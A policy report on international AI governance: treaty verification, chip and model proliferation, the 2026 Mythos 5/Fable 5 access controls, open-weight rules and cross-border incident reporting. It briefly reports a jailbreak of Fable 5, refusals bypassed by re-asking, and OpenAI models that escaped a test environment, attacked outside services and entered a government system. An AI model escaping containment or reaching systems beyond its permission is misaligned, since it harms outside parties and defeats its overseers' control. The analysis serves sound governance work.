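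States will need a procedure for settling any remaining doubts. In a challenge inspection, one party names a suspicious site and inspectors visit at short notice. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and treat a refusal as a warning. It might be better to let an inspection go ahead unless most members object, but neither power is likely to accept a body that can outvote it.

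### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and arms reduction treaties

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses and concluded that verification was essential. Several of its cases show how verification works and how it fails.

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, much as defectors had exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. IAEA inspectors then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations. An AI treaty should therefore give inspectors a way to receive and follow up information from outsiders, since a state that cheats will try hardest to hide from the official inspection system.

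The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. Its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Separating the findings from the penalties helps inspectors stay credible, but it leaves enforcement to the great powers. This would be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because the United States and China are among the states most likely to break one in a dangerous way, and as permanent members of the Council, each could veto action against itself.

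A deal can collapse even when verification works. Iran accepted strict nuclear limits and inspections in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance as American sanctions returned. States considering an AI treaty will want protection against a partner that learns what it wants and then leaves. One way is to open facilities in stages, so that neither side reveals much before the other does.

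Under START I, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 1994, each side inspected the other's sites, watched from satellites that the other had promised not to obstruct, and kept staff permanently outside certain factories to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A joint commission met several times a year to resolve complaints in private. This combination of methods would be a good model for two AI powers that do not trust an international agency. However, it depends heavily on the wider relationship. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty in August 2022 and cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation the following year.

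The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate with access to member states. The chemical industry resembles the AI industry more than the nuclear industry does, because ordinary companies handle the relevant materials for legitimate reasons. Syria still used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and the other members suspended some of its rights, a mild penalty for such a serious breach. AI negotiators might do better to agree in advance on a range of responses, starting with the loss of access to chips and shared technology.

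All these treaties also had to limit what inspectors could see. The United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI companies have similar worries.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than these precedents. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but the same chip can serve a hospital and later a forbidden training run. Inspectors can also watch a chemical weapons stockpile being destroyed, but a developer can copy a model in minutes, and nobody can prove that the last copy has been deleted. Physics fixes the difficulty of enriching uranium, and the START parties could argue for months about what counted as a missile without the missiles changing in the meantime. But the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so an AI treaty would need technical staff with the authority to adjust its limits quickly.

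## How can the spread of powerful AI systems be managed?

Criminals or reckless governments can still obtain powerful AI even if its developers build it carefully. States can make this harder by controlling the supply of chips, strengthening the security of models and regulating the terms on which developers let people use them. These measures tend to become less effective over time, so it matters how long each one delays the spread of powerful AI and what governments do in that time.

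### Seven routes

Powerful AI can reach a new owner or user in seven main ways. The delays in the table are rough judgements, because researchers have measured very few of them directly.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Main lever | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The means to train and run its own models | Export controls and checks on cloud customers | Months to a few years, less where smuggling is easy |
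| Stolen weights | A complete model | Security at the developer | Until the first successful theft |
| Open-weight release | A complete model, legally and usually free | Testing or waiting before release | Until any developer at that level releases its weights |
| Paid access | Use of a model that stays on the developer's computers | Identity checks, monitoring and blocking | As long as the developer enforces the rules |
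| Training on another model's outputs | Some of that model's abilities | Limits on bulk use and bans on suspicious accounts | Probably weeks or months |
| Published methods | Knowledge of how to build a model | Secrecy | Until someone else finds the method |
| Moving staff | Know-how that nobody has written down | Employment contracts, visa rules and security clearance | Probably months |

Chips are the easiest item to control because their manufacture and ownership are both concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent out much of this capacity, so the figure does not show who uses it. But a US rule requiring these five companies to check their large customers would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

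Smuggling weakens export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Many of the chips may have gone through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

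The controls may still have slowed China down. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American companies also had a head start, so it is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the controls. The United States once planned a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set different limits on chip purchases for different groups of countries. According to the American think tank NIPP, the Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled innovation.

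A model's weights are a large file, so one theft can undo years of export controls. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and limiting how many employees can access them. American rules also require a licence to export the weights of certain closed models. This requirement would not stop a thief, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the government was not enforcing it.

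Paid access is easier to reverse, because the model never leaves the developer's computers. However, customers can train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Developers can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

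Secrecy about methods delays rivals only until they make the same discovery, and it makes outside safety research harder. Staff who change companies also take knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. California, home to several leading laboratories, bars most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Governments can restrict visas or require security clearances, but this may push talented people towards rival countries.

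How long controls delay access to an AI capability depends on the fastest route still available. If export controls would hold a country back for three years, but an open-weight model with the same capability comes out after five months, anyone who only wants to use that capability waits five months. Chip controls still matter for a state that wants to build the next generation of models itself, or to run existing ones for millions of people.

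### How far behind are open-weight models?

While only closed models have an ability, their developers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the models. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a good measure of how long governments have to prepare.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI has estimated the average lag on its own index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag for hacking ability alone.

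| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days, up from 64 at its release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

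AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. They also lack active defenders, so success does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. The gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

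The true gap may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. However, AISI did not try very hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

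Progress also comes in jumps, so the average lag between open and closed models is unreliable for planning. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest advances in hacking ability since its testing began, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances. If they do, the ability will be cheap to use, judging by one long simulated attack that cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable older closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year.

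### Why controls buy time

Sytsma's economic framework, written for RAND, explains why such delays are temporary. In the model, each actor, such as a state or a criminal group, compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, the cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The authorities will tolerate some of them, such as allied governments, but the number they have to stop keeps growing even if their policy stays the same.

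A simple calculation, with numbers that are not Sytsma's, shows how much time a control can buy. Suppose the cost of a capability falls tenfold every T years, and a control multiplies that cost by k. An actor with a fixed budget then has to wait an extra

T × log₁₀(k) years.

If the cost of a capability falls tenfold every two years (T = 2), as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, doubling the cost delays access by about seven months, and raising it tenfold delays access by two years. If the cost fell tenfold every year, doubling it would delay access by less than four months. Actors who can already afford the higher price are not delayed, so such controls mainly affect those for whom the capability is only just worth its cost.

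According to Sytsma, a regime of controls fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Going by the logic of the model, and not by Sytsma's own wording, the conditions are probably these:

- falling costs keep adding actors who want the capability but whom the authorities will not tolerate
- the cost of enforcement rises with the number of those actors
- the total burden eventually exceeds what the authorities can sustain

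Governments can do little about the first condition in the long run, because technology improves anyway. They have more influence over how they enforce the rules and how much they can spend. Suppose the number of actors to be stopped doubles every year, and governments can spend up to 16 times as much as they do now. If they have to investigate each actor separately, as they might with smugglers, they reach that limit after four years. If they find a method whose cost grows only with the square root of the number of actors, they reach it after eight. A check built into every chip might work this way.

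Sytsma would use the extra time to build defences and to control the scarce resources needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Such controls suit biological weapons better than hacking. Someone with a model that can design a virus still needs DNA and laboratory skills, and governments can regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA. A hacker needs only a computer and a target with weak security, so the time is better spent repairing software.

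The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, likewise concluded that export controls cannot completely stop weapons from spreading but can gain valuable time by making them more expensive and harder to build.

### The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 controls

In June 2026 the US government tried a new kind of control, on access to two particular models. In April, Anthropic had released an early version of its Mythos model to a limited group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers did. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to the general public. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

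Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

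Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed certain trusted American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the jailbreak had raised national security fears, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and it had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of lacking seriousness.

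Anthropic's account is different. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and would not explain the threat. Another source said that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, the industry would have to stop releasing new models.

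The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same test on eight other models, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask.

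If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did not stop anyone from getting the help that Amazon's researchers got. The tests do not fully resolve the government's worry, though, because Mythos 5 is better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and an official who sees a small gap in the safeguards may reasonably fear a larger one. That fear would be a reason for more testing, but the government could have asked for more testing without cutting off every foreigner.

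Anthropic made several concessions before the controls ended. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

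**How allies reacted.** The EU spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition that such models can be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", the American radio station WOKV reported. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blames nobody and concludes that countries should diversify.

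At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, representatives of several allies asked Lutnick about a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. They argued it would strengthen their defences against China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries also signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

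The order worked against America's plan to sell its AI abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when revelations about American surveillance made foreign customers look for other suppliers. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time and recalls that distrust persisted long after the US government changed its rules. About 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI.

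The episode showed that a government can cut off a closed model worldwide within hours, which no control on chips could do. This was possible only because a single American company ran the model. Export law was also a crude tool for the job. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", and Reddie points out that it is unclear whether using a model over the internet should count. If it does, a company that builds the model into its own software has to control which employees can access it, even indirectly.

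The order had no effect on Chinese developers. While it was in force, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which rivalled Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By Raschka's figures, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on a general index when its weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after the embargo began. This suggests that one country can keep a lead to itself only briefly, although a general index does not measure hacking ability.

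Chatham House adds that blocking a release does not slow development inside the laboratories, and that the ban also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which could have helped test the models. However, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, and that government concerns also forced OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

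A group of countries might do better than the United States alone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a coalition of allies that agree on common rules for access, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all control important parts of the supply chain. Existing export control groups are a poor fit for AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. A coalition would cover more suppliers, but not the Chinese ones.

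### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to selected users, then to more as defences improve. In Project Glasswing, for example, companies responsible for critical software got a head start on repairing it before the public got a version of the model with strong safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic was planning to give 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos 5.

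The method works only if defenders use the head start well. The lag of 4 to 7 months reported by AISI gives them some time to find flaws, but a repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies would therefore need to deliver repairs faster as well as find more flaws.

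Choosing the first users is difficult because including more partners protects more people but increases the risk that one of them misuses the model or gives an outsider access. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A developer can limit the damage by monitoring how partners use the model and keeping the weights on its own computers.

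Limiting membership to a small group creates political problems. Kerry heard complaints from foreign diplomats even before the June order, because Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants. A repaired browser benefits its users everywhere, but nobody checks the software of a foreign power company outside the programme. Without agreed criteria for membership, the developer or its government can favour its friends. States could reduce complaints by agreeing on criteria such as good security and responsibility for essential services, and by including foreign AI safety institutes. They could also require evidence before each new stage, for instance that software companies have delivered the most urgent repairs.

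### Should powerful models have open weights?

Releasing an open-weight model is the opposite of staged access, since everyone gets it at once and nobody can take it back. But people can run the model privately, adapt it to their needs and study it in ways that a closed model does not allow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without an internet connection. Nobody can switch such a model off from another country, an advantage that seemed more theoretical before June 2026.

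Open models may also improve security, because defenders with little money can use them to check their own systems and many experts can look for faults in the models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in July 2026, and his company leads an alliance of more than 230 members for open security tools.

The main argument against open release is that mistakes are permanent, because developers cannot monitor, repair or withdraw downloaded copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

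Some open models have hardly any safeguards to begin with. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested it, but AISI got round this by asking again.

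Rules on releasing AI models should be strictest for models that go beyond what people can already obtain, and could become looser once others catch up. If an equally capable model is already available to download, blocking another one protects almost nobody and gives up its benefits. Blocking the first open model with a dangerous new ability could do more to protect people.

Özcan and colleagues propose graded rules along these lines. They would make the degree of openness depend on a careful assessment of the risks, and allow full release only with credible evidence that safeguards or other measures can contain them. A simple version might have four levels:

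| Result of the tests | Permitted release |
|---|---|
| No important new danger | Open weights at once |
| Some new danger that defenders can reduce | Open weights after a delay, with advance warning to defenders |
| Serious danger, but safeguards work while the developer runs the model | Paid access only |
| Serious danger that safeguards do not contain | Selected users only, or no release |

Such a scheme would depend on tests of what a model can do, and missing an ability matters more when the release can't be reversed. A cautious rule would require testing the model without any safeguards, on the assumption that attackers will remove them all.

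No major power applies rules like these yet. Europe's voluntary code of practice asks developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they cannot monitor use afterwards. The American framework for voluntary reviews exempted open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials were considering including them. China's rules for generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on matters such as content control and users' rights than on dangerous abilities.

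In July 2026 officials in Washington also debated whether to ban Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a preference for slower methods, such as procurement rules and pressure on American companies that use the models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes bans, arguing that they would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A ban would also do little to limit proliferation, because criminals could still download the models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, thinks the dispute is mostly about money and market power.

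Graded rules would achieve little without China, because Chinese companies make the most capable open models. These companies gain users worldwide by releasing weights, so Beijing would want something in return for restricting releases. But China also has companies and power stations to protect from hackers. The two governments might start with a narrow agreement to test new open models for a few dangerous abilities and warn defenders before any release that goes beyond what is already available.

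### Access in exchange for restraint

The usual model for offering access to AI in return for commitments is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

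The bargain has lasted well. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is part of the reason, along with the alliances that gave countries such as Germany and Japan American protection. Its failures include India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

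Sharing technology can help a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The danger is greater with AI because the same model can repair one hospital's software and attack another's, whereas a power station and a bomb are different objects. Sharing access to a model like Fable 5, which has safeguards and stays on its developer's computers, might be the closest counterpart to supplying a safe power station, while handing over the model's weights would be more like giving away an enrichment plant.

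Access that the supplier can withdraw also gives the recipient a reason to keep its promises. Suppose access is worth one unit a year to a country for ten years. If the country cheats and the supplier finds out and withdraws access after two years, the country loses eight units, so it will keep its promise unless cheating is worth more than that. If it already has the model's weights, it loses nothing by cheating.

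But the recipient also has to trust the supplier. If the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will end access after two years however the recipient behaves, it expects to lose only 4 by cheating. The events of June 2026 probably made America's allies more worried about this. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process and apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. A credible bargain would have to state when the supplier may cut off access, and give the recipient notice and a chance to object.

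*IAEA Solution* (2022) examines this kind of exchange in a mathematical model of a technology race. It finds that a leader can sometimes obtain restraint from a laggard by sharing part of its technology, but whether this works depends on the size of the gap between them. Under certain conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Intuitively, a leader has little reason to share technology with a country that could not build dangerous AI anyway. A country close behind may prefer to keep competing, and the leader risks its narrow lead by helping it.

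Under an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would promise not to build frontier models in exchange for access to American ones. Most countries cannot build frontier models anyway, so their promise is worth little to the United States today, though it will become more valuable as the cost of building them falls. They could also offer, for example, to prevent chip smuggling or refuse to host secret data centres. China's restraint would be worth far more, but access to American models is unlikely to secure it, since China can build good models itself. Beijing would probably want the United States to accept limits too. Many non-nuclear states already complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, and an AI treaty that restrained only the countries that are behind in AI would face the same complaint from the start.

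Open-weight models are another obstacle, because a country that dislikes the American terms can download a Chinese model without promising anything. The United States and China are also competing for partners, through Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization respectively. Chips are better bargaining tools than models because nobody can copy them and their owners need newer ones every few years. The suppliers would still have to agree not to undercut each other's conditions. Nuclear suppliers formed a group to set common export terms only after India's nuclear test.

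## How can states limit harms from AI and respond to them together?

Controls on chips and models delay the spread of dangerous AI but don't stop it, so governments also have to prepare for harm they fail to prevent. Governments can make an incident less likely, limit its damage, and respond once it happens. A country can act alone to limit damage on its own territory. Making incidents less likely usually requires help from the countries whose companies build the models. Responding well requires a prompt warning from whoever notices the problem first, who may be abroad.

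| | Making it less likely | Limiting the damage | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Repairing software, blocking suspicious users of AI models | Backups, separate networks, a way to work without computers | Warning other targets, removing the intruder, pursuing the attackers |
| AI help with biological weapons | Safeguards in models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Disease surveillance, protective equipment, spare capacity to make vaccines | Identifying the pathogen, alerting other countries, treating the sick |
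| AI system acting outside its operator's control | Safer training, sealed test environments | Limits on what the system can reach, a shutdown method that works | Cutting off the system, finding any copies, telling the people affected |

Risks with the same expected loss can need very different preparation. Suppose hackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's hospitals, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. An engineered disease that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing each year, and would cost $10 billion, has the same expected loss. But the hospitals can learn from about ten successful attacks a year, while the health ministry may have no earlier case to learn from when the disease appears.

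Hackers try so often that some will get through, so backups and quick warnings are valuable. Biological weapons require more emphasis on prevention, because an epidemic can spread faster than countries can respond. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, nearly eleven months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time needed to 100 days. An outbreak that doubled every week would still grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days if nothing else slowed it.

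How states can respond to an AI system acting outside its operator's control depends largely on whether the operator can still switch it off. If the operator can, the incident may resemble an ordinary security breach. If the system has copied itself to computers elsewhere and can hide its activity, there may be no effective response, and prevention matters most. The OpenAI models that attacked outside services in July 2026 had escaped a closed test environment, which is much easier than staying out permanently.

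### What would happen after an incident abroad?

Another OpenAI incident crossed a border in June 2026, when a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were affected. In a worse, hypothetical case, an unreleased model could get into a foreign hospital network, disable the appointment system and copy its tools onto rented servers in a third country.

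The hospital's security staff or the developer would have to detect the incident. The hospital might see only an intruder and be unable to tell that it was an AI system, or whose. The developer might know sooner, but reporting rules often give it days to disclose the incident. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Europe's voluntary code of practice allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports go to the developer's regulators, and no general rule requires a regulator to pass them on to the country where the damage occurred. A government can't promise to warn other countries within a day if its own companies have two weeks to report to it.

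The cybersecurity agency in the hospital's country would probably classify the incident by severity on its own national scale, such as the UK's, which has six categories. Governments have not agreed on an international scale for AI incidents that they could use to decide when to call each other urgently, although the OECD published a common framework for reporting such incidents in 2025. First ratings can be badly wrong. Japan provisionally rated the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale, then at level 5, and only after a month at level 7.

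The agency could notify other governments through existing contacts between national computer emergency teams, or through the directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents that the United Nations has kept since 2024. These contacts work best between countries that already trust each other. No treaty specifically requires a state to notify others of an AI incident.

The developer would then need to share technical details, such as records of the model's actions and the tools it used. AI safety institutes have the expertise to interpret this material, but their international network is not an emergency service. The developer might also withhold records to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping other attackers.

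Attributing harm from AI, or working out who was responsible, involves finding out which model acted, who was running it, and whether anybody intended the result. Police and intelligence agencies would do this work, and their governments would decide whether to announce the findings. Rivals seldom accept each other's findings. In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for attacks on Microsoft's email software, and China denied it. The UN secretary-general can send independent experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but governments have set up nothing similar for AI.

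Containment would fall mostly to companies. The developer could stop a model that runs on its own computers, and the cloud company in the third country could shut down the rented servers. There may be no company that can stop an open-weight model. A foreign government that wanted the servers shut down might have to rely on the cloud company's goodwill, because formal requests for legal help between countries often take months. Governments would be unwise to count on the kind of luck that slowed the WannaCry malware, which spread to about 150 countries within days in May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address that he found in the malware's code, and the address turned out to work as an off switch.

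The hospital would have to recover with help from its own government and insurers. For nuclear accidents, a second 1986 convention sets out how a country can request foreign help and who pays for it. States have no such agreement for AI. The hospital might also have to sue the developer in a foreign court to get compensation.

The last step is to learn from what happened. At present the developer would probably write the main report on its own failure. Civil aviation has a better method. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. The investigators aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. An AI version would give both the hospital's country and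 the developer's country a place in the inquiry.

### Two older warning systems

States have adopted binding rules for reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The nuclear rules are in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), and the disease rules are in the International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005. The table compares both agreements with what is publicly known about the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

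| | Nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and endanger people in another state | Any event that may be an international health emergency | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event, and urgent events need an assessment within 48 hours | None published |
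| Who gets the report | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | The other government |
| What if the state keeps quiet? | No procedure | WHO can use other sources and ask for a first reply within 24 hours | Nothing published |
| Fixed penalty | None | None | None published |

States adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986 in reaction to the secrecy around the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April, and the outside world found out two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. The convention requires a notifying state to give the time, place and nature of an accident, and to follow up with details such as the weather and the likely path of the radiation. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

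Serious accidents are rare, so it is hard to judge how well states comply with the convention. After the Fukushima accident, the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for more timely and detailed information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied having an accident. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention didn't apply. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data to the organisation that monitors nuclear tests.

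The health regulations are more exact. They require a report when an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread to other countries, or it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, including smallpox, must always be reported.

China's handling of COVID-19 showed the limits of these deadlines. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about pneumonia cases. WHO asked for more information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories also had the virus's genome for days before scientists published it. However, the rule that lets WHO act on other sources did work, because WHO could ask without waiting for a formal report.

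Governments have good reason to keep quiet about dangers, since reporting them promptly can hurt their economies. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. WHO can demand reasons for such restrictions but cannot overrule them. Similarly, an AI company that reports a dangerous failure could lose access to foreign markets, which gives its government a reason not to disclose the failure.

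An AI agreement could copy the health regulations' short list of questions. The questions might be whether the damage is serious, whether the system behaved in a way its developer did not expect, whether the incident affects another country, and whether that country could mistake it for an attack. The Medicare incident would probably meet three of these tests even though it seems to have done little harm. Reporting such minor incidents would be useful because it would let officials practise before a major one. The agreement should also let governments act on reports from companies, researchers and victims. Swedish workers and European monitoring stations discovered nuclear releases because radiation drifts across borders, but a failure inside a company's data centre may leave no trace abroad until somebody is hurt.

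### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI risk since 2024, but the published texts contain much less than officials have described. The first, on human control of nuclear weapons, is the narrowest and clearest. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached it in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI risk in Geneva that May.

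On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes these as incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted the idea. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

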